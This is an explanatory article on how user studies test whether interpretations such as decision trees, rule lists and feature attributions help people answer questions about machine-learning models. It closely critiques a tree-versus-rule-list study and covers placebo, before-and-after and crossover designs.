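# User studies of whether interpretations help people answer questions about machine-learning models

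## What these studies measure

In a user study of interpretability, people look at a description of a machine-learning model and answer questions about it, and researchers score the answers against a key. In a simple case, the participant sees a small decision tree for diabetes risk. The top box splits patients by whether they are over 50. "No" leads to "low risk", and "yes" leads to a second box, which splits patients by whether they have high cholesterol. There, "yes" leads to "high risk" and "no" leads to "low risk". The participant is asked what the tree predicts for a 62-year-old smoker with high cholesterol, follows two branches and answers "high risk". A harder question is whether the prediction would change if the patient stopped smoking. It would not, because smoking is not in the tree, and a participant who answers "yes" has probably used medical knowledge instead of the tree.

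Researchers run these experiments because calling a model interpretable is a claim about whether people can understand it. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability to explain something, or present it in understandable terms, to a human. They complained that much of the field relied on a "you'll know it when you see it" standard, in which researchers declared a class of models interpretable and then built better models of that class. An experiment can test whether a given person can use a given model, such as a decision tree.

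### Black-box models and interpretations

A black-box model is one whose inputs and outputs anyone can observe but whose workings are too complex to read. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, is an example, and so is a neural network. An interpretation is anything that researchers show a person to make a model understandable. Four kinds come up repeatedly in this literature:

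- A decision tree is a branching series of tests: "Over 50? If yes, high cholesterol? If yes, high risk."
- A rule list, or decision list, is an ordered chain in which the first rule that fits decides: "If over 50 with high cholesterol, high risk; else if a smoker, high risk; else low risk."
- A decision set is a collection of rules in no order, each of which applies on its own: "If over 50 with high cholesterol, high risk. If under 30 and a non-smoker, low risk."
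- A feature attribution scores how much each input feature contributed to a prediction: "Age +0.3, cholesterol +0.2, smoking 0."

A tree or a set of rules can be the model itself, in which case the reader sees exactly what the computer runs, or it can approximate a black box. To build an approximation, a researcher runs the black box on many inputs, records the outputs, and fits a tree to the resulting pairs. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) did this in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, then compared their trees with rule lists in a user study with machine-learning graduate students.

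Fidelity is how closely an approximation agrees with the model it describes. If f is the black box and T is the tree extracted from it, the simplest measure is the share of new test inputs x for which T(x) = f(x). For example, if f is a forest and the tree gives the same answer for 180 of 200 new patients, the tree's fidelity is 0.90. Fidelity is separate from accuracy about the world, because a tree can perfectly copy a forest that makes bad predictions.

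### Reading, predicting and working

A study that gives participants a decision tree extracted from a random forest can measure whether they read the tree correctly, whether they can predict the forest's output, or whether they do a real task better, such as finding the patients for whom the forest's predictions are wrong. Papers often describe a result about one of these as if it were about another.

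Imperfect fidelity makes participants' accuracy at reading the tree differ from their accuracy at predicting the forest. If participants read the tree correctly 95% of the time, the tree's fidelity is 0.90, and reading errors are equally common whether or not the tree agrees with the forest, then participants correctly read a tree that agrees with the forest 85.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855). With only two possible outputs, they also match the forest when they misread a tree that disagrees with it (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005). In total, they match the forest 86% of the time. The same answers therefore score 95% if the researcher takes the answer key from the tree and 86% if the researcher takes it from the forest. Even perfect readers would match the forest only 90% of the time.

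With feature attributions, the gap between reading an interpretation correctly and predicting the model's output can be wider. A participant may correctly read that age mattered most for one patient and still have little idea what the model would output for the next, because the scores describe a single prediction. There is no gap when the interpretation is a decision tree that is itself the deployed model. High scores on questions about either the interpretation or the model do not establish whether seeing the interpretation helps anyone work better.

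Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how close they come to the real task. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do all or part of that task, such as doctors making diagnoses with the system, and researchers check whether the explanations lead to better detection of errors, new facts or less discrimination. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that an important baseline is how much human-written explanations help other people with the same task. In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one, which allows more participants, often lay people, at lower cost. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher uses a formal quantity, such as the depth of a tree, as a stand-in for interpretability.

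Question-answering studies are human-grounded. The opening example includes two of the experiments that Doshi-Velez and Kim list under that heading. In forward simulation, a person gets an explanation and an input and must say what the model will output, "regardless of the true output", so the right answer is the model's output even if the model is wrong about the patient. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and must say what change to the input would alter it. Doshi-Velez and Kim also list a less demanding experiment, in which people see pairs of explanations and pick the better one. This task measures preference and has no answer key.

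In their scheme, question-answering studies can help justify a formal measure such as tree depth, as well as judge a single method. They consider such a measure a reasonable target mainly once experiments with people have shown that it tracks what people can use. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), which Doshi-Velez co-wrote, is an attempt to supply such evidence for decision sets. Its controlled experiments, in two domains and with three tasks, found that some kinds of complexity hurt people's performance more than others, and that the pattern held across tasks and domains. A developer can use such results to decide what to penalise when training a model.

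The label "human-grounded" is slightly imprecise when the participants are practitioners. Working out what a model does is part of their job, so a question about a model's behaviour is closer to their real work than to a patient's or a judge's. The task is still simplified, because the question is well defined and has a known answer.

### Why researchers score answers instead of asking for opinions

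People's reports of whether an interpretation helped them are easy to collect but are a poor guide to how well they can answer questions about the model.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports the clearest numbers, from an experiment that varied how correct the explanations were and had participants predict the model's behavior and rate the explanations on five statements. The five ratings correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) but weakly with accuracy at predicting the model (0.24 at most), so they measured something consistent, but mostly not understanding. Ratings fell as the explanations got worse, but more slowly than prediction accuracy did. At full correctness, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At the 70% and 55% correctness levels, where prediction accuracy was substantially lower, 40% and 37% still agreed.

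*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) found much the same with placebic explanations, which have the form of an explanation but give the user nothing to act on. Users reported being satisfied with them, and satisfaction correlated only weakly with test performance. In the study, an expert system taught people about Social Security choices, a subject unfamiliar to them. The effect may be strongest in such settings, because novices have little to check an explanation against. But some experts have also been vastly overconfident about explanation methods they helped design, according to work cited in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025).

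*Perceived System Predictability* (2026), in a review of earlier experiments, notes that users can prefer and trust one decision-support interface but perform worse with it than with an alternative. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) warns against relying on ratings or on proxy tasks, the simplified tasks that stand in for real work.

Ratings still have some value, because people may not open an interpretation they dislike, and a study can collect both ratings and answers with little extra effort. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) did this for a system that makes recommendations to groups. Each participant saw a text explanation, a graph or no explanation, and answered six questions that had right answers. Before and after the questions, they also rated two statements, "I understand how the model works to predict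 the best recommendation for the group" and "I can predict how the model will behave". The analysis used the later ratings, which participants gave after trying to use what they thought they knew.

### Two early experiments

An early experiment of this sort, reported in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011), compared formats that data analysts already considered readable. End users worked on problems using decision tables, binary decision trees, propositional rules and oblique rules. A decision table is a grid that lists combinations of conditions and the class each one leads to. Propositional rules test features one at a time, while oblique rules test a weighted sum of several features, such as "twice the age plus the cholesterol reading exceeds 300". The experiment measured accuracy, response time and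 participants' confidence in their answers. Participants did significantly better on all three measures with decision tables, and also voted them the easiest to use.

*An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (2021) used the same three measures, plus a rating of effort, with crowd workers who read rules in several visual layouts. Its pre-registered hypotheses predicted differences in speed but no substantial differences in accuracy, because the tasks were easy enough for most people to get right. Comparisons on such easy tasks have to rely on response time.

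*Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) studied a new format, the decision set, and had a specific theory of why it should be easier to understand than familiar ones. In a decision list, each rule after the first applies only when no earlier rule does. The third rule in one of the paper's lists, for example, classifies patients aged 60 or over with a body mass index above a threshold as having diabetes, but a reader has to remember that it covers only patients who matched neither of the first two rules. Rules in a decision set have no "else", so a reader can take them one at a time.

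In one study, 47 students from a data mining course at Stanford each saw either a decision set or a decision list, both learned from the same medical records. They answered ten true-or-false questions about whether part of a patient's record was enough to be certain of the diagnosis. For example, one question described a patient with a respiratory illness who smokes, followed by "can you be absolutely sure that this patient suffers from Lung Cancer?" With the decision set in the paper, the answer is no, because the relevant rule also requires an age of at least 50. In two further questions, students described in their own words the patients who have a given disease, and two evaluators marked each description right or wrong.

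| Measure | Decision set | Decision list |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false questions correct | 97% | 82% |
| Seconds per true-or-false question | 28 | 36 |
| Written descriptions correct | 81% | 17% |
| Seconds per correct description | 113 | 397 |

A student who guessed on every true-or-false question would score about 50%, so the students who read a list understood much of it. They did badly, however, when they had to write descriptions. Their most common mistakes included forgetting the negations that earlier rules impose, as the theory predicted. The timing of the descriptions is weaker evidence, because Lakkaraju and colleagues timed only correct ones. If about half the students saw a list, the figure of 397 seconds is based on roughly eight answers.

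The set and the list also differed in more than format. Different algorithms produced them, and on the medical data the list had no rule for two rare blood cancers, while the set covered every disease. Some of the 15-point difference in accuracy could come from what the rules contained rather than from the word "else". Since both models were their own interpretations, with no black box to explain, the study measured how well people could read the rules, not the rules' fidelity to another model.

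### How rare such tests are

Experiments like these are rare. Suh and colleagues worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research literature, for papers whose title or abstract mentions explainable or interpretable AI, and found 18,254 from the past decade. A narrower search for those that also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" left 253. Three people scored each paper on whether it tested its method with humans. They dropped 16 as off topic, and 128 of the remaining 237 included a human test. Those 128 are 54% of the 237 and 0.7% of the full 18,254.

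The 0.7% is best read as a lower bound. The researchers opened only the 253 papers, so they missed any human test that an abstract left out or described in terms outside their search. The printed search terms pair "human" or "user" with words like "experiment", "test", "trial" and "feedback", but not with "study". The abstract of Lakkaraju and colleagues mentions "interpretable machine learning" and "a user study", so the paper matches the broad search but not the narrow one, and it would be counted as untested despite the experiment described above.

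Suh and colleagues reply to this worry that even a tenfold undercount would raise the share only to 7%. That allowance may be too small, since they also cite a 2023 survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five included an evaluation with users. The two samples differ, and the true share across the field could lie anywhere between the two figures, but even the higher one leaves most papers without evidence from users.

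The 128 tests also varied in quality. Thirteen papers did not say how many people took part, and several relied on two or three domain experts. Many tests only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, yes or no, or had them choose between it and an obviously worse alternative. Suh and colleagues did not count how many tests asked questions with known answers, but it cannot have been all of them.

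## A complete example comparing decision trees with rule lists

Bastani and colleagues asked 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning to answer questions about decision trees and rule-based alternatives. Their study is a good example because the paper reproduces the form participants filled in, so readers can work through the questions and see where the design is weak. The paper first appeared in May 2017 and went through five revisions, the last in January 2019. The abstract of the May 2018 version reports the user study.

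*Interpreting Predictive Models for Human-in-the-Loop Analytics*, a later working paper by Bastani, Bastani and Kim, covers the diabetes half of the study again and adds some detail about the mistakes participants made.

### The four models

The main black box was a random forest that predicted whether a patient had a high or low risk of type II diabetes. The data came from the medical records of 578 patients, each with more than 380 features, mostly diagnoses and prescriptions.

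To extract a tree from the forest, the researchers first fitted a statistical model of patients' characteristics. At each point where the tree might branch, their algorithm then generated 1,000 artificial patients who met all the conditions leading to that point, ran the forest on them, and chose the test that best separated "high risk" from "low risk" outputs. The artificial patients matter most deep in the tree, where few real patients are left to learn from. The finished tree had 31 nodes (15 tests and 16 endpoints). It first tested whether the patient was over 50, and it classified anyone 50 or younger as "low risk" without further tests.

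The alternative was a rule list, which a different algorithm learned from the same forest's outputs. In short form, it reads:

1. Under 41: low risk
2. Otherwise, on tramadol (a pain medication): high risk
3. Otherwise, on etodolac (an arthritis medication): low risk
4. Otherwise, high cholesterol and a smoker: high risk
5. Otherwise, high blood pressure: high risk
6. Otherwise, under 53: low risk
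7. Otherwise, restless legs syndrome: low risk
8. Otherwise, no high cholesterol: low risk
9. Everyone else: high risk

The second black box was a controller for the cart-pole problem, a standard exercise in which a simulated cart moves left or right to balance a pole on top of it. Here the study compared a 15-node tree with a decision set of four rules and a default.

This decision set was another rule list. Under the form's instructions, the topmost matching rule applied, so participants could not read each rule on its own. In the first question about it, the cart's velocity is 0.5 and its position is 0.3, so one rule gives "left" because of the velocity and a lower one gives "right" because of the position. The correct answer is "left" only because the velocity rule comes first. The cart-pole half of the study therefore provides no evidence about unordered rules, such as those that Lakkaraju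 and colleagues tested.

### The questions

In this within-participants design, each participant saw all four models and answered 16 questions: five about each diabetes model and three about each cart-pole model. For both diabetes and cart-pole, the researchers randomised whether the tree or its alternative came first.

The instructions told participants to answer from the model's structure and ignore what they knew about the subject, even if the model looked wrong. Participants were also told that a question should take one or two minutes, and to choose "Skip" if they could not work out the answer in about two.

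The diabetes questions came in pairs, one for each format:

| | Decision tree | Rule list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Are healthy patients over 50 who take no medication at high risk? | The same, for patients over 53 |
| 2 | Does being over 50 put patients at relatively higher risk? | The same, for being over 41 |
| 3 | What else must we know about patients over 50 with high cholesterol and a clear pre-operative exam? | What else must we know about patients aged 41 to 52 on arthritis medication? |
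| 4 | In which group might chronic lower back pain newly introduce a high risk? | In which group might high cholesterol newly introduce a high risk? |
| 5 | Which group should a stop-smoking programme target? | The same |

The first two questions had two options each, the third had four, and the last two had three. Someone who picked at random and never skipped would get about 38% right with either format.

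Question 1 is forward simulation. In the rule list, rules 1 to 5 do not apply to a healthy 60-year-old on no medication, because the patient is over 41, takes neither drug, and has neither high cholesterol nor high blood pressure. Rule 6 does not apply because the patient is over 53, and rule 7 does not apply because the patient does not have restless legs. Rule 8 applies because the patient's cholesterol is not high, so the prediction is low risk and the answer is "no". The reasoning is simple, but the reader has to reject seven rules before reaching the one that applies.

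Question 3 tests whether people understand what "otherwise" does. For a 45-year-old on arthritis medication, rule 1 does not apply. If the patient also takes tramadol, rule 2 gives high risk, and if not, rule 3 gives low risk. Either way, the list reaches a prediction by the third rule, so the patient's cholesterol, smoking and blood pressure are irrelevant. The only missing fact is whether the patient takes tramadol.

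Question 5 is about a subgroup. Smoking appears only in rule 4, alongside high cholesterol, so the programme should target patients over 41 with high cholesterol. Another option limits this group to patients on arthritis medication, but rules 2 and 3 already determine their predictions, so giving up smoking would not change those predictions. Bastani and colleagues considered this kind of question important because an interpretation of the whole model can reveal a feature's effect within a subgroup.

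### The results

Participants answered the diabetes questions more accurately with the tree than with the rule list. The researchers averaged each person's score over the five questions for each format, then used a paired t-test to compare each person's two averages. If the formats were equally easy, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in 50 (p = 0.02). There was no significant difference on the cart-pole questions.

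The clearest gap was on the question about which rules matter for patients on arthritis medication. Of the 46 participants, 65% answered it correctly, compared with 91% for a similar question about the tree. According to Bastani and colleagues, many participants kept applying rules further down the list after an earlier one had decided the case.

Both groups of students made mistakes because they treated the rules in an ordered list as independent. Students in Lakkaraju and colleagues' study forgot that a rule applies only if no earlier rule matches, and the students here forgot to ignore later rules once one had matched.

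There is also a logical reason to expect readers to have trouble with rule lists. *No silver bullet* (2023) gives a short list in which the rule that fires tests five features. Two of them are enough to explain the prediction, because whenever the rule's conditions on those two hold, some rule in the list gives the same prediction whatever the other three are. A reader would naturally cite all five, though. Seeing that two are enough requires checking several rules together, and the paper notes that such reasoning may not be immediate for an average decision-maker. This is an argument rather than a test with people, but it suggests that the difficulty is not limited to the diabetes list.

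### Checking the answers against the forest

The answer key came from the interpretations, so the researchers also checked whether its answers were true of the forest. They were true for all four questions with the tree and for three of the four with the rule list. The check probably left out question 3, which depends on the order of tests in an interpretation and has no obvious equivalent for a forest.

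This check involved no participants. It measures the fidelity of the answer key, and a difference of one question in four is very little evidence on its own. However, the difference is in the same direction as in a broader comparison by Bastani and colleagues, who found a fidelity of 0.94 for the extracted tree and at most 0.87 for the rule list. On their scale, 1 means that the interpretation perfectly separates the patients the forest classifies as high risk from the others, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

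The tree did better on both readability and fidelity. The user study measured only how well people read the interpretations, so the more readable format would have scored higher even if it had been less faithful.

The questions also did not test whether anyone could use the tree to find a fault in the forest. The researchers consulted three physicians for that. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol and no pre-operative exam, the tree predicted a low risk of diabetes for anyone who had a fungal nail infection, abdominal pain or blood in the urine, or who took arthritis medication, and a high risk for everyone else. The physicians found this branch odd because none of these factors should protect against diabetes.

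The physicians suggested that patients with more diagnoses see their doctors more often, and so get more advice on avoiding diabetes. The researchers then checked older patients with high cholesterol at other providers, and found that diabetes was more common among those who had not visited in the past year than among those who had visited once. This is good evidence that a tree can help experts find a problem, but the physicians did not do the same exercise with the rule list, so the study doesn't show which format is better for this.

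### Problems with the design

**The time limit was only a request.** Participants could spend five minutes on a hard question. This would tend to help the harder format, since careful people could make up for the difficulty with extra time, so it probably does not explain the tree's advantage. But the accuracy scores mix people who gave up after two minutes with people who kept going. The form also gave an estimate of 15 minutes for the whole study, which is less than a minute per question and may have made some people hurry.

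The researchers timed only two people. Both were faster with the tree, and they averaged 44 seconds per tree question and 57 seconds per rule-list question. If they were typical, most answers came well within the two-minute limit and it rarely mattered, but two people are too few to tell.

**The questions were different for each format.** This was hard to avoid, because the two models use different features and a question needs a correct answer in each. But a difference in accuracy could then come from the questions instead of the format.

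On question 3, for example, which produced the gap of 65% to 91%, the rule list and the tree had different wrong options. One wrong option for the rule list combined pain medication, the right answer, with cholesterol, restless legs and smoking, which are irrelevant. This option is tempting for anyone who is unsure where to stop reading. In the tree version, each option named one fact or none. The difference matters for the overall result because a 26-point gap on one question out of five shifts the average by about 5 points.

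**Question 4 seems to have two correct answers.** In the rule-list version, participants had to choose the group in which high cholesterol "might" newly introduce a high risk. The options were patients over 41, patients over 41 on arthritis medication, and patients over 41 who smoke. The intended answer is presumably the smokers, because of rule 4.

But high cholesterol also moves a 60-year-old non-smoker with no other listed condition from low risk to high risk. Without high cholesterol, rule 8 applies and the patient is at low risk. With it, rule 8 no longer applies, and rule 4 still does not because the patient does not smoke, so the patient reaches rule 9 and is at high risk. This makes "patients over 41" look correct as well.

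High cholesterol does not raise the risk level of every smoker. Smokers on tramadol are already at high risk, and those on etodolac without tramadol stay at low risk. One could still argue that smokers are the better answer because the effect is more consistent among them. High cholesterol moves a 45-year-old smoker with no other condition from low to high risk, but an otherwise identical non-smoker stays at low risk because of rule 6. However, the intended answer is correct only because of the word "might" in the question, and that wording makes the broader answer correct too.

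The tree version has a similar problem. Its options were patients over 50, those over 50 with high cholesterol, and those over 50 who smoke. If back pain might introduce a high risk for someone in either of the narrower groups, it might do so for someone over 50. The ambiguity therefore affects both formats, but there is no reason to think it affects them equally. Bastani and colleagues argue that their questions were fair because a majority of participants answered each one correctly, but most participants can choose the intended answer even when a question is ambiguous.

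**The study used only one model of each format for each task.** The researchers chose the models at random from those they had generated, so they could not have picked a flattering pair, but we don't know how much the results would have differed with other pairs. This rule list tests age twice, with four rules in between, and its eighth rule is about *not* having high cholesterol. A list without these awkward features might have been easier. Recruiting more students would make the comparison between this tree and this list more precise, but would not show whether the result holds for trees and lists in general.

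Bastani and colleagues point out that the tree won despite being much larger, but the difference in size is also less impressive than it sounds, because someone predicting the outcome for one patient follows only one path. The path through the odd branch that the physicians found has at most seven tests, while a reader of the list may have to go through eight rules. Size probably matters more for questions about groups of patients, which require people to compare paths. The working paper also reports that users struggled with trees of more than 32 endpoints. This tree had 16, so the result should not be generalized to much larger trees.

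**The cart-pole test could easily have missed a real difference between the formats, so it doesn't show that they were equal.** It had only three questions per format, each with two options, so guessing would give 50% on average. Two of the questions asked whether the controller ignored the cart's position and whether it treated left and right symmetrically. Both answers were "no" for the tree and for the decision set, so a participant who worked them out for one format could reuse them for the other.

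### Which conclusions survive

The most solid finding, which concerns only the rule list, is that about a third of graduate students with machine-learning training could not correctly say what else they needed to know about a patient on arthritis medication. The list had only nine lines, and the students could take their time. The bundled option may have made the question harder, but students who chose it still misunderstood how the list works. Researchers should not assume that people shown a rule list will understand "else if", even if those people can program.

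We can also be fairly confident that this tree was easier to use than this list for these questions. Each person used both formats in random order, so differences in ability or practice are unlikely to explain the result. The problems with questions 3 and 4 make it less clear how much easier the tree was. A simple check would be to repeat the analysis without those two questions, or to accept both answers to question 4, and see whether people still do better with the tree.

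The step from there to the claim that trees are easier to understand than rule lists is much weaker. Bastani and colleagues note that they used a single dataset and a small, highly specialised group of participants, and they call the study "somewhat compelling evidence" that their trees are at least as interpretable as rule lists. That description seems about right for the diabetes models, though the timing data and the cart-pole result add little evidence.

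Evidence about understanding from other settings would help, but preferences cannot replace it. In *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion* (2026), participants consistently preferred decision trees to explanations based on probabilities or counterfactuals, and the designers chose trees for their prototype. The designers say further research is needed to establish whether the trees improve understanding.

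## Choosing what to compare and in what order to show it

Bastani and colleagues showed every participant both a tree and a rule list, which was the right comparison for finding out which is easier to read. It could not show that either one helps people understand the forest, because nobody answered questions about the forest without an interpretation. Each claim about an interpretation needs its own comparison:

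| Claim | Conditions to compare | Mistake that is easy to make without the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Format A is easier to read than format B | A and B | Taking a high score for A as a strength of the format, when the questions were easy |
| The interpretation helps people predict the model | With it and without it | Crediting the interpretation with what people could have worked out anyway |
| The content of the interpretation helps | The real one, a placebo and none | Crediting the content with an effect that any plausible text would have had |

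### Comparing with no interpretation

People can often predict a model's outputs fairly well from common sense and a few examples. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) measured how well undergraduates could predict neural networks' outputs before seeing any explanations. The students were right 63% of the time for a network that classified film reviews and 71% of the time for one that predicted people's incomes, where guessing would have given 50%. If a researcher had tested only people with explanations and found 75% accuracy on the income data, that would be 25 points better than guessing but only about 4 points better than the students did without explanations.

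Hase and Bansal also chose inputs so that the network was wrong as often as it was right. The income network was right about 83% of the time on ordinary test data, so a participant could have predicted its outputs on that data about 83% of the time just by giving the true answers.

The group without the interpretation still needs to see examples of the model's inputs and outputs. If one group saw examples and explanations and the other saw neither, the examples alone could produce the difference between them. Hase and Bansal first showed students examples of inputs and outputs, then showed the same examples with explanations added. The questions also have to make sense to both groups. If the interpretation is a decision tree that explains a random forest, someone who has never seen the tree can't say which feature it tests first, but can predict what the forest will output for a patient,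 so the correct answers have to come from the forest.

Written explanations need extra care because they often repeat other information. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had language models turn feature attributions for electricity forecasts into short texts. Because the texts repeated much of the information in the attributions, the researchers included the attributions in both conditions and added the text to only one.

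### Comparing with a placebo

Comparing an explanation only with no explanation cannot show whether people responded to its content or to getting any explanation at all. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni et al., 2018) reports that most studies use only this baseline. It also describes an experiment in which people were more willing to go along with a request that came with a justification, even one that contained no meaningful information. In a user study, the equivalent of that empty justification is a placebo explanation, like those used in *Beyond Satisfaction*.

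That study divided 189 people equally into three groups, which got no explanations, placebos or real explanations. Participants chose the ages at which imaginary people should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. In ten practice scenarios, everyone saw the best ages and the size of their errors after answering. The placebo for one long-lived person said only that claiming at 70 would pay the most in the long run. The real explanation said that people with long lifespans should claim later to get larger monthly payments, a principle that participants could apply to the next case. Everyone then answered ten test scenarios without explanations.

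| Group | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in test (years) | Improvement (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.23 | 2.87 | 0.36 |
| Placebo | 3.36 | 3.05 | 0.31 |
| Real explanation | 2.95 | 2.52 | 0.43 |

In the test, people who had seen real explanations did better than people who had seen placebos (p = 0.0025). The evidence that they did better than people who had seen no explanations is weaker. They earned significantly larger bonuses for accurate answers (p = 0.04), but the difference in error was not significant (p = 0.07).

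The apparent benefit of real explanations also depends on the control. It is 0.53 years compared with the placebo and 0.35 years compared with no explanation. The placebo group did slightly worse than the group with no explanation, though that difference could easily be chance. The researchers report that these two groups performed equivalently, but they counted any difference under half a year as equivalent, a margin larger than the 0.35-year benefit of real explanations over none.

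Participants were equally satisfied with the AI agent whether it gave them real explanations or placebos. A companion paper, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), argues that comparing explanations only with no explanation is flawed, because almost any explanation that isn't obviously false will raise satisfaction. The Social Security results support this only in part, since the placebo group was no more satisfied with the practice section than the group with no explanations.

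Lukassen and colleagues made their placebos differently, by shuffling the explanations so that each forecast appeared with one written for another case. This kept the length and style the same. Language models standing in for human readers then judged how large each forecast's error was. Their accuracy was 45.0% with no explanation, 47.9% with the real one and 45.8% with the placebo, differences small enough to be due to chance. Their average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90, respectively. These results are weak evidence about human readers, but the shuffling would work just as well in a study with people.

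Researchers disagree about whether a wrong explanation is a fair control. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, recommends that studies comparing methods use other explanations, such as random ones, as a baseline. *Beyond Satisfaction* calls random, misleading or false explanations generally unsuitable as a baseline. This objection is sound for question-answering studies, because a false explanation can lower scores. If participants get 60% right with a real tree, 50% with a scrambled one and 60% with none, the real tree has not helped. A study that uses a shuffled or random explanation should therefore also include a condition with no explanation.

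### Asking people before and after

In a two-phase design, participants answer questions without an explanation and then answer again with one. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used this design with 28 student volunteers, who predicted how GPT-4 would answer yes-or-no questions.

In the first phase, participants saw a question, the model's answer and a follow-up question. For example, the first question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the follow-up whether it could outrun a sports car. Participants predicted the model's answer to the follow-up and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In the second phase, they also saw the model's explanation of its original answer. The instructions stressed that participants should guess what the model would say, even if they thought that answer was wrong.

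Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. The change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 6 across the seven methods the researchers used to write the follow-up questions. Each method supplied 100 questions, so even the largest gain was six more correct answers.

Hong and Roth conclude that explanations consistently improve prediction for both people and language-model judges, but only the judges' gains were large. The weaker judge improved by about 30 points on average and the stronger one by about 15. Unlike the human participants, the judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer. Much of the weaker judge's improvement came from guessing more often. In one comparison, it attempted 62% of questions without explanations and 94% with them, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 77% to 76%.

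The small human gain is hard to interpret because participants always did the task without explanations first, then with them. By the second round, practice at predicting the model could have raised their scores, and fatigue could have lowered them. No group did the task twice without explanations, so we can't tell how much of the 2-point gain would have appeared anyway, or whether fatigue hid a larger benefit. The fixed order also makes the rise in confidence hard to interpret, and without a placebo, that rise could also be a response to seeing any explanation.

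Hong and Roth followed the procedure of Hase and Bansal, who wrote that any improvement in the second phase was "attributable only to the addition of explanations". This claim is too strong, because their students also studied the examples a second time and answered the same questions again. Hase and Bansal considered one other cause, regression to the mean, in which people who happen to do badly at first tend to score closer to average later. But they found that the largest gains came from groups that had started above average or very close to it.

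Their results also give some reason to think practice was not the main cause. LIME, a feature-attribution method that approximates the model around one input, raised accuracy on the income data by 11 points. The other four methods, tested in the same way, raised it by an average of 3 points. If practice alone had raised accuracy by 11 points, the groups using the other methods should have improved by about as much, unless their explanations lowered accuracy. The estimates are imprecise, though, with margins of error of about 9 or 10 points each.

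*Beyond Satisfaction* shows how large the mistake could be. Between practice and test, people with real explanations improved by 0.43 years and people with no explanations improved by 0.36 years. A before-and-after study of only the first group might credit the explanations with the whole 0.43 years. The difference between the two improvements, 0.07 years, is probably too low an estimate, because explanations had already started to help during practice. The difference between the groups in the test, 0.35 years, is a better one. For the first phase to serve as a baseline, it has to finish before anyone sees an explanation.

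The remedy is to have everyone answer without explanations, then have a randomly chosen half answer again with explanations and the other half answer again without them. The estimated effect of the explanations is the first group's improvement minus the second group's. If accuracy rises from 60% to 70% with explanations and from 60% to 66% without, the explanations added 4 points. *State2Explanation* (2023) used a version of this design. People played scored games of Connect 4 before and after spending time with an expert computer player. Those who received explanations of the computer's strategy improved significantly more than those who received none. They also improved more than people who were told only which move the computer would make, which is much like a placebo.

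Even in this design, answering the first set of questions may change how people use the explanation. Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, discuss an experiment that gave some respondents a fact about foreign-aid spending. The estimated effect of that fact differed substantially when respondents had already given their opinion once. If participants might learn from the first phase what to look for, researchers can add a third group that skips it.

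### Using the same people or different people

In a between-participants design, each person sees only one condition, so nothing can carry over from another. But people vary a lot, and one group may happen to include more people who are good at reading trees. Only a large sample makes such chance differences unimportant.

A within-participants design, which medical researchers call a crossover trial, compares each person's scores under two conditions. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2015) explains why it needs fewer people than a between-participants design. Each participant supplies a score for both conditions, which halves the number required, and differences in ability cancel out, which reduces it further. If ρ is the correlation between a person's two scores, a within-participants study needs (1 − ρ)/2 times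 as many people for the same precision. With ρ = 0.5, 20 people are enough instead of 80. This matters a great deal when the participants are practitioners, who are hard to recruit.

When each person sees several models, the order of conditions can affect the scores. Practice makes people faster and more accurate on later models, and fatigue does the opposite. Both are easy to deal with if they affect every model equally. Answers and ideas that people carry from one model to the next are harder to deal with, as in the cart-pole questions, where "no" was the right answer for both formats.

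Balancing the order removes carryover only if it is equally large in both directions. Suppose a tree truly adds 10 points to people's accuracy at predicting a forest. People who see the tree first remember some of it and keep 6 of those points when they later answer without it, while people who start without the tree carry nothing over. In the first round, the tree group is 10 points ahead. In the second round, people who now have the tree are only 4 points ahead of people who have just lost it. The average is 7 points, even if exactly half the participants had each order. In general, with equal numbers in each order:

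estimated effect = true effect + (carryover into the tree condition − carryover into the no-tree condition) / 2

Ho and Min give a similar example, in which a problem-solving prompt changes how people approach later problems as well as the current one. They advise against using counterbalanced designs to estimate a treatment's average effect unless practical constraints require it.

A between-participants design is therefore safer for comparing answers given with and without a tree for the same forest. It is also safer for placebos, because someone who has just read a real explanation may notice that the next one is empty. A within-participants design suits comparisons between formats, as long as each format describes a different model or the questions have different answers.

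### Randomising and balancing the order

The simplest protection against practice and fatigue is to choose each person's order at random, but in a small study this can easily produce unequal groups. If a researcher flips a coin for each of 12 participants to decide whether the tree or the list comes first, the chance of an even split is only 23%, and the chance of a split of 8 to 4 or worse is 39%. Suppose practice adds 5 points to whichever model comes second. If eight people see the tree second and four see the list second, practice raises the tree's average score by 3.3 points and the list's by 1.7, which gives the tree a false advantage of 1.7 points.

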